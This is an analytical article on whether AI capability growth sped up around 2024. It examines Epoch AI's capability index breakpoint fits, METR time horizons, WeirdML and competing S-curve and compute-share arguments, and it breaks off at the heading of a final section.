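The interval for the slope ratio is entirely above 1, which supports a real speedup, but it ranges from an increase in slope of less than a third to more than a tripling. The interval for the date spans 17 months, from three days after GPT-4's release to about three weeks before o1-preview's, so the exact day in April deserves little weight.

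These intervals treat each model's score as exact, which matters most for the oldest models, whose scores are the least certain.

### The weak baseline

Six record-holders came out before the break.

| Model | Release date | Score | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (DeepMind) | December 2021 | 104.0 | 82–110 |
| GLaM (Google) | December 2021 | 109.0 | 89–116 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and NVIDIA) | January 2022 | 110.0 | 94–127 |
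| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | March 2022 | 118.6 | 104–122 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 125.8 | 115–133 |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | February 2024 | 126.6 | 118–131 |

A straight line fits the models before the break poorly. The record rose by almost 15 points in the first 97 days, by 7 over the following year and by less than 1 in the year after that. The fitted line misses Gopher, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by 5 to 7 points each, and these three models account for about three quarters of the squared error in the whole fit. After the break, no model is more than 3 points from the line.

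The earlier rate therefore depends heavily on where the series starts. From Gopher to Claude 3 Opus, the record rose by about 10 points a year, which would make the later rate about one and a half times as fast. Starting from GPT-3.5, only three months after Gopher, it rose by about 4 points a year, and the later rate would be nearly four times as fast. Progress after April 2024 is faster than either baseline, so the evidence for a speedup is much stronger than the evidence for its size. Each calculation uses only two models, and the intervals for the early scores are so wide that much of the jump from Gopher to GPT-3.5 could be measurement error.

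Epoch AI advises caution with estimates from before 2023 and reports that leaving those models out does not substantially change its conclusions. However, leaving them out does not produce a sounder baseline, because on the same scores, a series starting in 2023 would have only three record-holders before the break: Meta's LLaMA-65B at 109, GPT-4 at 126 less than three weeks later, and Claude 3 Opus at 127 almost a year after that. LLaMA-65B would be a record-holder only because it was the first model in the series, since GPT-3.5 had scored nearly 10 points more a year earlier.

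### The fit in the Rosetta Stone paper

Ho and colleagues had already looked for a break in their own data, which start in 2023. Their paper presents the method mainly as a way to spot future accelerations, for example if AI systems began to automate AI research. When they applied it to past data, they also found a break in April 2024. Capability grew by 0.352 units per year before the break and 0.689 units per year after it, a ratio of 1.95. On Epoch AI's scale, the two rates are about 8.4 and 16.4 points per year, very close to the December figures.

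The ratio was just under 2, the threshold Epoch AI had set for an acceleration. Epoch AI treats a positive result as a reason to investigate further, because the same procedure often found accelerations in simulated data that had none. Adding the models from before 2023 lowered the ratio to about 1.7 and moved the break to mid-2024.

The two analyses share most of their benchmark results and the same basic method, so neither independently confirms the other. Across the two, reasonable choices about the data move the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.95, a much narrower range than the bootstrap interval.

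Ho and colleagues also made a forecast that did not require a breakpoint. They extended the trend from the start of September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, and found that it slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They chose that date because it was close to the worst possible time to make a forecast. A trend measured in September 2024 would already include the first months after an April break, which may be one reason the error was small.

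The faster rate has continued since. Adding a year's growth to Gemini 3 Pro's 154 points gives about 162 at the rate before the break and about 170 at the rate after it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November 2026, a new record. The comparison is approximate because Epoch AI changed its method that month. Álvarez and Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, replaced the least-squares fit with one that estimates a range of plausible values for each model's capability.

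The new method cannot handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI enters 99.9% instead. Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the index is sensitive to that choice. The December 2025 estimates predate the new method, so neither the change of method nor this problem affects them.

### The parallel fit to METR's data

Epoch AI also looked for a break in METR's time horizons, using results from the old task suite. It found that growth became 40% faster in October 2024, six months after the break in the index. That is a slope ratio of 1.4, compared with the 1.8 implied by METR's own doubling times for that suite. Part of the difference probably comes from how the lines are fitted. METR fits a separate line to the models released since 2024, and that line can start at the low point left by a slow year. Epoch AI's two lines have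 to meet, so the later one starts at the level the long-run trend has reached.

The two series agree, which is some reassurance that the speedup is not a quirk of how either group scores models. But they cover many of the same models, and both give a lot of weight to tasks whose results a computer can check. METR's time horizons are now also one of the 59 benchmarks in the index, so future agreement between the two will partly reflect shared data.

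### One break or a gradual change

Epoch AI compared its two-line fit only with a single straight line, so its result cannot distinguish a sudden break from a gradual speedup. In its summary of the Rosetta Stone paper, Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations may be more continuous than a single break. In the December analysis, it left the comparison with a smooth curve for later work, which it published four months later as *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026).

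## Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves on four measures

The December 2025 analysis compared how closely one line and two lines fit scores that Epoch AI already had. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI tested how well eight kinds of curve predict the scores of later models. On three of its four measures, two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, gave the best forecasts. On the fourth, a single line did best, so that measure shows no acceleration.

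Comparing curves by their forecasts doesn't require the penalty for extra parameters that AIC and BIC apply, because a curve that fits noise in the old scores will tend to predict the new ones poorly.

### The four measures

Two of the measures are the ECI and METR's time horizon. Epoch AI added its earlier score for GPT-3.5 to the ECI, so that the series starts in March 2022, and it took the logarithm of the time horizons.

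The third measure is an index of mathematical ability. It combines results on MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, two sets of competition problems, with those on the much harder FrontierMath and on MathArena, a collection of recent competitions. Epoch AI used the same S-shaped equation as for the ECI but applied it to individual questions, so each question has its own difficulty and slope. It again set Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score to 130 and GPT-5's to 150.

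The fourth comes from the second version of WeirdML, a benchmark of 17 unusual machine learning tasks. In one of them, a model has to write a program that learns to recognise a circle, square, triangle, pentagon or star from 512 points, many of which are noise. Guessing can earn a decent score on some tasks, and on others no program is likely to reach 100%, so Epoch AI rescaled each accuracy so that a floor counts as 0 and a ceiling as 1. For example, in a task on predicting the results of chess games, always guessing that White wins is right about half the time. With a floor of 50% and a hypothetical ceiling of 80%, an accuracy of 65% would count as 0.5.

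The ECI includes WeirdML and several mathematics benchmarks, and all four measures cover many of the same models. Agreement among three of the measures is therefore weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

### The eight curves

In the formulas below, t is the number of years since the first model in the series. The formulas follow Epoch AI's order, from the slowest implied growth to the fastest.

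| Curve | Formula | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | A constant rate of progress |
| Reasoning split | A separate line for each type of model | Reasoning models have their own level and their own rate |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two joined lines | At most one change of rate, on a date estimated from the data |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | A rate that keeps rising, but ever more slowly |
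| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | A rate that rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | A rate that rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | A rate that rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | A score that becomes infinite on a finite date |

These assumptions are more extreme than they look for the time horizon, because its scores are already logarithms. An exponential curve in those scores means that the time horizon's doubling time keeps shrinking.

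The reasoning split is the regression epidemiologists use to separate a jump from a change of slope, but with the type of model in place of the date. When there is a break, the split and December's two joined lines each have four parameters. The joined lines use one of these for the date of the break, while the split uses it for a jump. For a growing series, the smooth curves can only bend upwards, so only the split or the piecewise fit could show a slowdown.

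### Forecasting from an expanding window

Epoch AI compared the curves by expanding-window cross-validation, which imitates a forecaster who makes a new prediction each time a model comes out. It fitted each curve to the models released up to a cutoff, predicted the scores of later ones and measured the error. It then moved the cutoff forward by one model and repeated the procedure until the data ran out. The error is the root mean square error,

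RMSE = √(average of (predicted score − actual score)²),

so one large miss costs more than several small ones. Epoch AI averaged this error over all the cutoffs. It also tried forecasts of the next model alone and of all models within 3, 9 and 12 months, but chose six months in advance as the main test. Choosing in advance matters, since an analyst with five options could otherwise report the one that gave the neatest answer.

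A single window shows how the curves' forecasts diverge. With a cutoff at the end of June 2025, the data are the 11 models that had set an ECI record, from GPT-3.5 to o3-pro, and four more records follow in the next six months. The forecasts below use Epoch AI's December 2025 score for GPT-3.5 and its September 2026 scores for the rest.

| Model | Actual score | Single line | Quadratic | Reasoning line |
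|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 145.3 | 152.0 | 150.5 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 146.9 | 155.7 | 152.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 147.9 | 158.4 | 154.6 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 148.5 | 159.9 | 155.5 |
| RMSE | | 5.1 | 4.7 | 1.6 |

The single line is too low because it includes the slow early years. The quadratic is too high because it extrapolates the jump to o1-mini and o1 into continued acceleration. The reasoning line, fitted only to the five reasoning models among the 11, from o1-mini to o3-pro, is much more accurate than either. Extended to June 2026, it gives 162.6, compared with 153 for the single line and 173 for the quadratic. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 that month. A match this close is partly luck, but the other two curves each missed by about ten points.

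The first ECI cutoff was June 2024, before any reasoning model existed. A single line through the record-holders up to then predicts 130 for o1-mini and 131 for o1, which scored about 137 and 143. The split could not have predicted these higher scores either, since there were no reasoning models to fit a second line to. Its advantage comes from later cutoffs, where the second line can be fitted without the older models. That advantage is evidence about how progress continued after the change, but little evidence about whether anyone could have predicted the change.

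The comparison also favours the split in a way that is hard to correct for. Epoch AI chose the candidate curves in 2026, when everyone knew that reasoning models had done well. The split uses each model's type as well as its date, while the other seven curves use only the date. Someone choosing curves in June 2024 would have had little reason to include the split.

Many of the forecasts overlap, so there are fewer independent tests than forecasts. For example, GPT-5 is one of the models predicted from three successive cutoffs, those after Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o3-pro. Only three six-month windows fit between June 2024 and April 2026 without overlapping. The scores also contain a little hindsight, because Epoch AI estimates all ECI scores together and old ones shift slightly as new results arrive.

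### Results on three measures

Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts overall for the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Epoch AI found that reasoning models had a one-time jump in performance and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. The December analysis found a slope ratio of 1.85, just below that range, even though it used joined lines, which turn any jump into extra slope. The different baselines explain some of this gap, because the December series began in 2021 with several large gains that made its earlier slope steeper.

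On each of the three measures, several other accelerating curves did nearly as well. Epoch AI concludes that progress has sped up relative to a single line but that it can't determine a precise growth rate. The choice of curve affects forecasts because a pair of lines implies one change followed by steady progress, while an exponential or a hyperbola implies that progress will keep getting faster.

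To see whether the ranking depended on how it counted models, Epoch AI prepared each series in four ways:

- only models that set a new record on release, as in December;
- the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record;
- the record on every day, which stays flat until a new model beats it;
- the record on every day, with a straight line drawn from each record to the next.

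The first two versions give a busy month more weight than a quiet year. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus came out 352 days apart and contribute two points to the list of records, as many as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out 16 days apart. The daily versions count the longer gap as 352 days. Drawing a line between records also prevents a company from making progress look faster just by releasing models more often. But the daily versions contain no more information than the lists of models, so their thousand or so points don't amount to a thousand observations.

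Epoch AI reached the same main conclusions in all four versions. It then tested how much the ranking depended on particular models by leaving out one model at a time, or a continuous tenth of the daily data, and comparing the curves again. It counted any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials among the best-performing curves.

A curve can easily pass this test with so little data. If a series has 20 models or fewer, a curve joins the set if removing a single model is enough to put it ahead. Epoch AI calls the method approximate and says it is not a formal statistical test. It can show that a ranking depends on one release, but the probability that the surviving curves include the right one is unknown, and the method doesn't account for errors that affect many scores at once.

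### The exception: WeirdML

A single line gave the best forecasts on WeirdML. Epoch AI suggests that the test's format may be the reason. A model has five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on that kind of work. According to the benchmark's page, *WeirdML*, each program has to finish within 120 seconds on one graphics processor. The model sees the program's output and its accuracy on the test data after each of the first four attempts, and only its best attempt counts.

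A later experiment by the benchmark's developer supports part of this explanation. In *Agentic WeirdML* (2026), two models acted as coding agents on the same 17 tasks. They could explore the training data and test programs before submitting them, but still had only five submissions.

| Model | Regular WeirdML | With an agent's tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4% | 87.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 88.3% |

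The regular format clearly lowers the scores of recent models, and by different amounts. With tools, both models scored fairly close to the ceiling, since the best results of any model on each task average 92.3%. But the format could explain a missing acceleration only if tools help recent models more than they would have helped older ones. The experiment can't show whether they do, because neither of its models came out before 2026.

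The other explanation is that WeirdML has little early data. It leaves out models from before mid-2023, most of which couldn't take in enough text at once to attempt the tasks, so it covers little more than a year before o1-preview. Epoch AI's first cutoff for WeirdML was January 2025, when reasoning models were already available, so its forecasts hardly test the change itself.

The developer ran into the same difficulty in *WeirdML Time Horizons* (2026), which converts the scores into time horizons like METR's. No one had timed people on the tasks, so the developer asked four AI models to estimate how long a typical researcher would need. The best model's horizon rose from 24 minutes (GPT-4, June 2023) to about 38 hours (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026), doubling every 4.8 months (95% interval 3.8 to 5.8). The developer saw no kink in 2024 but gave this little weight because only a couple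 of models came before that point.

WeirdML is weak evidence against a general acceleration because GPT-4's horizon is so uncertain. The horizon doubled about every 166 days from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June 2024, and about every 138 days from then until Opus 4.6, a slope ratio of only 1.2. But the interval for GPT-4's horizon runs from 4 to 51 minutes. If the true figure was 51 minutes, progress after June 2024 was 2.3 times as fast as before, which is as large a speedup as on the other measures. If it was 4 minutes, progress slowed down. The small speedup may therefore reflect fast progress in 2023 as much as slow progress later.

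Epoch AI also warns that the three measures with an acceleration consist largely of programming and mathematics. Developers have worked hard to improve models in these subjects, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning is easy to apply. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. But WeirdML, the exception among the four measures, also consists of programming tasks that a computer scores. If the exception is real, the subject and the ease of checking can't fully explain the difference, and the way a model has to work must matter too.

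### The September 2026 update

On 1 September 2026 Epoch AI fitted the two lines again with ECI data up to August. It assumed the split rather than repeating the comparison of eight curves, and it used only scores starting with GPT-4, which it regards as the first true frontier model in the standard data. It fitted each line to the models that beat every earlier model of their own type.

| | Non-reasoning models | Reasoning models |
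|---|---|---|
| Number of record-holders | 10 | 13 |
| First | GPT-4, March 2023 | o1-mini, September 2024 |
| Last | GPT-4.5, February 2025 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 |
| Points gained per year | 6.4 | 14.2 |
| Value of the line on 12 September 2024 | 132.6 | 137.3 |

Epoch AI rounds the rates to 6 and 14 points a year. Their ratio is about 2.2, near the low end of the range from April.

The last row gives the size of the jump. On the day o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the older line, which is nearly nine months of progress at the older rate. If the older line is extended to June 2026, the gap grows to about 18 points. The jump accounts for a quarter of that gap and the steeper slope for the rest.

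Alibaba released two versions of one of its Qwen3 models on the same day in July 2025, and they give a rough check on the jump. The "Thinking" version scored 144.8 and the "Instruct" version 139.0, a difference of 5.7 points. Their 90% intervals do not overlap.

A jump in September may also help explain why the December analysis, which used joined lines that can't show a jump, put the break in April. The data also contributed. The December series had a single entry for Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May 2024, with a score of 132.3. The September data list two versions, one from May with 127.2 and one from late September with 132.7. The December analysis seems to have given the May release a score that belonged mostly to the later version. Correcting this would tend to move its break towards the arrival of reasoning models.

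Progress along the reasoning line has been steady. The record rose by 13.4 points in the 329 days from o1-mini to GPT-5 and by 12.5 points in the 306 days from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, a little under 15 points a year in both periods. No record-holder is much more than 2 points from the line. The exponential and the hyperbola predict faster progress in the second period than in the first, so another few months of data have made a single change of rate more plausible than continuous acceleration, though they don't rule out a mild curve.

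Epoch AI drew a 90% prediction interval for the next record-holder at each date. It refitted the lines to 500 resampled versions of the ECI and added the usual scatter of models around a line. For 1 January 2027 the forecast is 170 points, with an interval from 166 to 176. The interval assumes that the line's slope won't change again.

The first new record fell almost exactly on the trend line. Barry and Lee (2026) report in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in mid-September, and the forecast for that week was 165.8. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, right at the top of the interval, against a mid-November forecast of 168. That result is harder to judge because Epoch AI had just moved the index to the new method that Álvarez and Barry describe, so the score and the forecast are not on quite the same scale. As of 3 December,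 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed no new fit of the trend that would resolve this.

### Splitting by type when nearly every model is a reasoning model

For simplicity, Epoch AI sorts models into reasoning and non-reasoning mostly by release date. It counts every model up to and including GPT-4.5, released on 27 February 2025, as non-reasoning, except o1-preview, o1-mini, o1, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It counts those models and every later one as reasoning models.

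The rule mislabels some models as reasoning models, including the Instruct version of Qwen3. This doesn't affect the reasoning line, because these models scored too low to set a record. But it ends the non-reasoning line, the only comparison group, in February 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, four months before a separate Thinking version, scored 140.6, nearly 3 points above the non-reasoning line extended to that date. This is only one model, but non-reasoning models may also have been improving faster than 6 points a year by then.

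The non-reasoning record rose by only 0.3 points from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus and by 11 points in the following year, so a rate of 6.4 points a year describes neither year well.

Reasoning and non-reasoning models overlapped at the frontier for less than six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. Only two of the 13 reasoning record-holders, o1-mini and o1, date from that period. The other 11 came out after the last non-reasoning model in the analysis. The comparison of slopes therefore largely compares 2023 and 2024 with 2025 and 2026, and the difference includes the effects of anything else that changed between those years. In a single list of ECI records, splitting by model type is the same as splitting by date at o1-mini's release, because no non-reasoning model has held the overall record since then.

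In the April report, Epoch AI acknowledges that the division is imperfect. Within a few months, developers began to use more computing power when models answer questions, to rely more on reinforcement learning late in training, and to have models write out their reasoning. The division doesn't separate the effects of these changes.

A single frontier also hides differences between companies. OpenAI made four of the ten non-reasoning record-holders and ten of the 13 reasoning ones, so the steeper line mostly reflects one developer's models. In November 2026, nostalgebraist looked at each company's own ECI record in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong, and found that the 2024 speedup was OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed no such change that year, but their rate of progress roughly doubled in late 2025, more than six months after the company released Claude 3.7 Sonnet,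 its first model on Epoch AI's list of early reasoning models.

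## The argument that the faster growth is temporary

Epoch AI's forecast for 2027 assumes that reasoning models will keep improving at their present rate. Two arguments from early 2026 challenge this assumption. The first is that reasoning is a technology with a ceiling, which models are now approaching. The second, which doesn't depend on a ceiling, is that developers raised their spending on reinforcement learning much faster than their total budgets, and they can do that only while reinforcement learning is a small share of the total. The first argument implies a plateau, and the second a return to roughly the old rate of growth.

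### Two S-curves multiplied together

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, propose that METR's results look exponential because one technology took over from another. In their account, base models, meaning models without any training to reason, improved quickly until adding more data and parameters became too expensive. Training models to reason then kept overall capability growing. Their equations are

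h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d) · k)
b(d) = σ(δ₁d + δ₂)
r(d) = σ(θ₁d + θ₂)

where h is the 50% time horizon, d the release date, b the base part and r the reasoning part. The switch k is 1 for a reasoning model and 0 for any other. The function σ is the same S-curve that Epoch AI uses for benchmark scores. Each part grows exponentially at first, reaches half its ceiling at a turning point and then levels off. The other Greek letters are constants that set the size, steepness and timing of the two curves. Because the parts multiply, reasoning that triples the horizon turns 10 minutes into 30 and one hour into three.

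An invented example shows how such a product can pass for an exponential. Both parts below triple every year at first. The base part turns in year 4 and the reasoning part in year 8:

base = 100/(1 + 3^(4 − t))
multiplier = 1 + 100/(1 + 3^(8 − t))

| Year | Base part | Multiplier from reasoning | Product | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | |
| 1 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 3.7 | ×3.0 |
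| 2 | 10 | 1.1 | 11 | ×3.0 |
| 3 | 25 | 1.4 | 35 | ×3.1 |
| 4 | 50 | 2.2 | 111 | ×3.1 |
| 5 | 75 | 4.6 | 343 | ×3.1 |
| 6 | 90 | 11 | 990 | ×2.9 |
| 7 | 96 | 26 | 2,507 | ×2.5 |
| 8 | 99 | 51 | 5,038 | ×2.0 |
| 9 | 100 | 76 | 7,569 | ×1.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 91 | 9,087 | ×1.2 |

The product roughly triples every year for six years, although by the sixth year the base part is growing by only a fifth. Extending the trend from year 6 would predict about 80,000 in year 10, nearly nine times the actual value. The slowdown also starts well before the second turning point, because on a logarithmic scale an S-curve has already lost half its early growth rate when it reaches its turning point.

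Ge and colleagues prove a general result for a simpler product of k S-curves, with turning points spaced evenly at a distance α of at least 2:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

Growth is exponential at first, at a rate of about k. The rate falls by about 1 at each turning point, and growth ends after the last one. Growth in this simpler version can only slow down, so it can't produce the shorter doubling time seen since 2024. The full model can produce it because of the "1 +" in its first equation. Reasoning adds almost nothing while r is small and accounts for most of the growth later.

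### The fit to METR's data

Ge and colleagues used METR's results for 15 frontier models on the old task suite, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. A single S-curve fitted to the models' time horizons has its turning point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. In the two-part model, the base part reaches its turning point on 21 November 2024, about two months after o1-preview came out, and the reasoning part reaches its own on 6 June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off.

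They also tried exponentials and splines (flexible curves) in place of the two S-curves. The last column below is the square root of their mean squared error, which gives a typical miss in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 |
| Two S-curves | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 |
| Two splines | 512 | 23 |
| Two exponentials | 2,875 | 54 |

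Measuring errors in minutes gives the early models almost no weight. A 5-minute error is nearly as large as the 5.4-minute horizon that METR measured for GPT-4 on the old suite, but only 3% of the 162 minutes it measured for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. An S-curve that turns in June 2025 and passes near the other 2025 results gives GPT-4 a horizon of well under a minute. Ge and colleagues chose their single S-curve to minimize the error in minutes, whereas METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, that they judged every curve on the data used to fit it, and that their two-part model has more parameters than METR's line.

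The bend in the single S-curve also depends on very few models. Only three of the models in its data, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, came out after the supposed turning point. From o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the horizon rose from 94 minutes to 162, doubling about every nine months, which looks like a slowdown. But Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days later, and its horizon on the same tasks was 289 minutes. Measured from o3 to Opus 4.5, the doubling time is four and a half months. METR published the Opus 4.5 result on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper, but the paper leaves it out.

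Opus 4.5, which the analysis omitted, contradicts the single S-curve. The curve's inflection point is in June 2025, when the frontier time horizon was around 100 minutes. An S-curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the implied ceiling is between three and four hours, but Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4.8 hours.

Ge and colleagues present their model as a plausible alternative and say it is not meant as a rigorous forecast. A later version, for the machine learning conference ICML, has the firmer title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

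### The share of compute spent on reinforcement learning

*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* accepts that growth has sped up but expects it to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable fraction of compute spending. For example, suppose a developer's training compute triples every year, while the part used for reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the total and grows tenfold a year until it reaches half.

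| Year | Total compute | Reinforcement learning | Share | Growth in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1% | |
| 1 | 300 | 10 | 3% | ×10 |
| 2 | 900 | 100 | 11% | ×10 |
| 3 | 2,700 | 1,000 | 37% | ×10 |
| 4 | 8,100 | 4,050 | 50% | ×4 |
| 5 | 24,300 | 12,150 | 50% | ×3 |

Another tenfold increase in year 4 would take 10,000 units, more than the developer's whole budget. From year 5 on, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total budget. If every tenfold increase adds the same number of points to a capability score, reinforcement learning's yearly contribution falls by about half, so progress slows even though the method works as well as before.

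Epoch AI had made much the same calculation in an article on the compute used to train GPT-5. It reasoned that tripling the compute for reasoning training would soon be like tripling the entire budget, so the growth rate probably couldn't last much more than a year. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) added that compute for reinforcement learning is probably slower and harder to scale up.

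The date of the slowdown depends heavily on reinforcement learning's starting share of the total, which developers mostly don't disclose. In the example, that share grows by a factor of 3.3 a year, so starting at 0.1% would delay the limit by almost two years.

The post's own evidence also complicates its argument. The post notes that progress was fast in 2024 and 2025 even though total compute grew no faster than before, and concludes that capability depends less on compute than people had believed. If better training methods and practice problems produced much of the gain, a limit on compute would slow progress by less than the example suggests.

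Such a slowdown would not undo the earlier gains. In two years, horizons double about 6.9 times at 3.5 months per doubling and about 3.4 times at 7 months. The faster rate therefore leaves them roughly ten times as long, or two years ahead of the old schedule. The author's best guess was that growth would slow in 2026 and 2027, with one scenario returning to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026. The post also includes the possibility that AI systems could speed up AI research and make growth even faster.

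### What an early curve says about its ceiling

METR had considered S-curves and rejected them. The early part of a logistic curve is almost identical to an exponential, so, as METR explains, small differences in the data can produce wildly different ceilings. If E is the value on the exponential and L the ceiling, the matching S-curve is

h = E/(1 + E/L)

When the exponential reaches 5 hours, a curve that levels off at 100 hours is at 4.8 hours, and one that levels off at 1,000 hours is at 5.0. METR estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at about 5 hours, with an interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours, which is far too wide to distinguish the two curves. After the exponential doubles seven more times, the first curve is at 86 hours and the second is at 390.

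This is a good reason to distrust a turning point estimated from 15 models. It isn't evidence that growth will continue, because data that can't locate a ceiling can't rule out a near one either. METR also rejected the logistic because it had seen no sign of a slowdown, but that describes only past growth. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* concedes that no process can grow forever but objects to how people use this fact. A forecaster who knows that a curve must flatten somewhere still can't infer from this whether it will flatten before a particular level.

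### Whether another method takes over

Ge and colleagues agree that a third S-curve could keep the exponential growth going. In their view, anyone who extends METR's trend line is counting on further breakthroughs as large as reasoning, and they leave it to experts to judge how likely those are.

Their model assumes that the base part has nearly finished growing, which recent data on pretraining loss can help test. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so it comes close to measuring the base part alone. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.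 This comparison supports splitting capability into two parts.

The later figures fit Ge and colleagues' model less well. In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 base models going back to GPT-3.5, tested on code from its own codebase. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability a model gave to each word or piece of a word that came next. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. This means the typical probability given to what came next rose by about 2% a year and then by about 17% a year. The base part of Ge and colleagues' model instead rises fast until late 2024 and then levels off.

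This faster improvement may be temporary too. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. On that view, the faster improvement will end once the company has caught up. The timing also fits the compute argument, since Epoch AI had expected that developers would go back to enlarging the whole training run once reinforcement learning could no longer grow faster than the budget, and that GPT-6 would need much more compute than GPT-5.

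The gain in pretraining has not yet clearly sped up progress at the frontier. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR observed in December that the ECI and METR's own capability index show no break to match the one in OpenAI's perplexity. METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer outputs. Alternatively, pretraining may have sped up just as reinforcement learning slowed down, which would look like steady progress from outside, but nobody has published the spending figures that could confirm this.

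A one-time gain could also speed up the frontier for longer than it speeds up any single company, because companies can make the gain at different times. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's speedup in late 2025 came from the same reinforcement learning gain that OpenAI had made a year earlier.

### Results since February 2026

If the compute argument is right, the doubling time should lengthen from its recent three or four months to about seven and stay there, and the ECI should go back to gaining 6 to 8 points a year. If Ge and colleagues are right, the doubling time should keep lengthening. Either change would take a while to detect. After seven months, a horizon that doubles every 3.5 months would be only twice as long as one that started at the same length and doubles every seven months, and that difference is about the margin of error on a single well-measured model. After fourteen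 months, it would be four times as long. A few months without a new record would be weak evidence of a slowdown, since the frontier horizon barely moved for the fourteen months after GPT-4 and then grew faster than ever.

The table compares three later METR results with a trend that doubles every seven months, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour time horizon in February 2025. METR published all three results after the date on Ge and colleagues' paper.

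| Model | Seven-month trend (hours) | Measured horizon (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3 | 12 (5.3–66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, measured in May 2026 | 4 | 16 or more (8.5–55) |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 6 | about 40, on newer and longer tasks |

The two-part model's forecast should have stayed near the middle column until July, when the trend reaches about five hours. The reasoning part can at most double after its turning point, and the base part can grow by less than that because it has already passed its own. In this model, the horizon could therefore never exceed 20 hours, and a limit nearer 10 is more likely. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were well above the forecast before the slowdown was due, and even the lower ends of their intervals are above the trend. GPT-6 Astra is at about twice the 20-hour maximum.

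These results refute the paper's dates and levels but not the idea of successive S-curves, because anyone can refit the model with later turning points and a higher ceiling. The idea will be testable again only if someone commits to new dates in advance.

The compute argument has held up somewhat better because it allowed for a slowdown as late as 2027, but there is no sign of one yet. Even measured from Opus 4.5, the horizon has grown faster than doubling every seven months, although the tasks differ between measurements. The ECI avoids that problem. If it had returned to its old rate at the start of 2026, the record would have been 160 or 161 in mid-September, but GPT-6 Astra scored 166. The scenario with seven-month doublings by the end of 2026 now looks very unlikely.

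AI progress looks less impressive on tests of real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons converted from ECI scores with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend. The gap in level is not evidence of a slowdown, because messy work could shorten every model's horizon by the same factor. The slow growth is more relevant, but it covers only four months, and it would count as a slowdown only if the same measure had grown faster before June.

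## Claims of a second acceleration since late 2025

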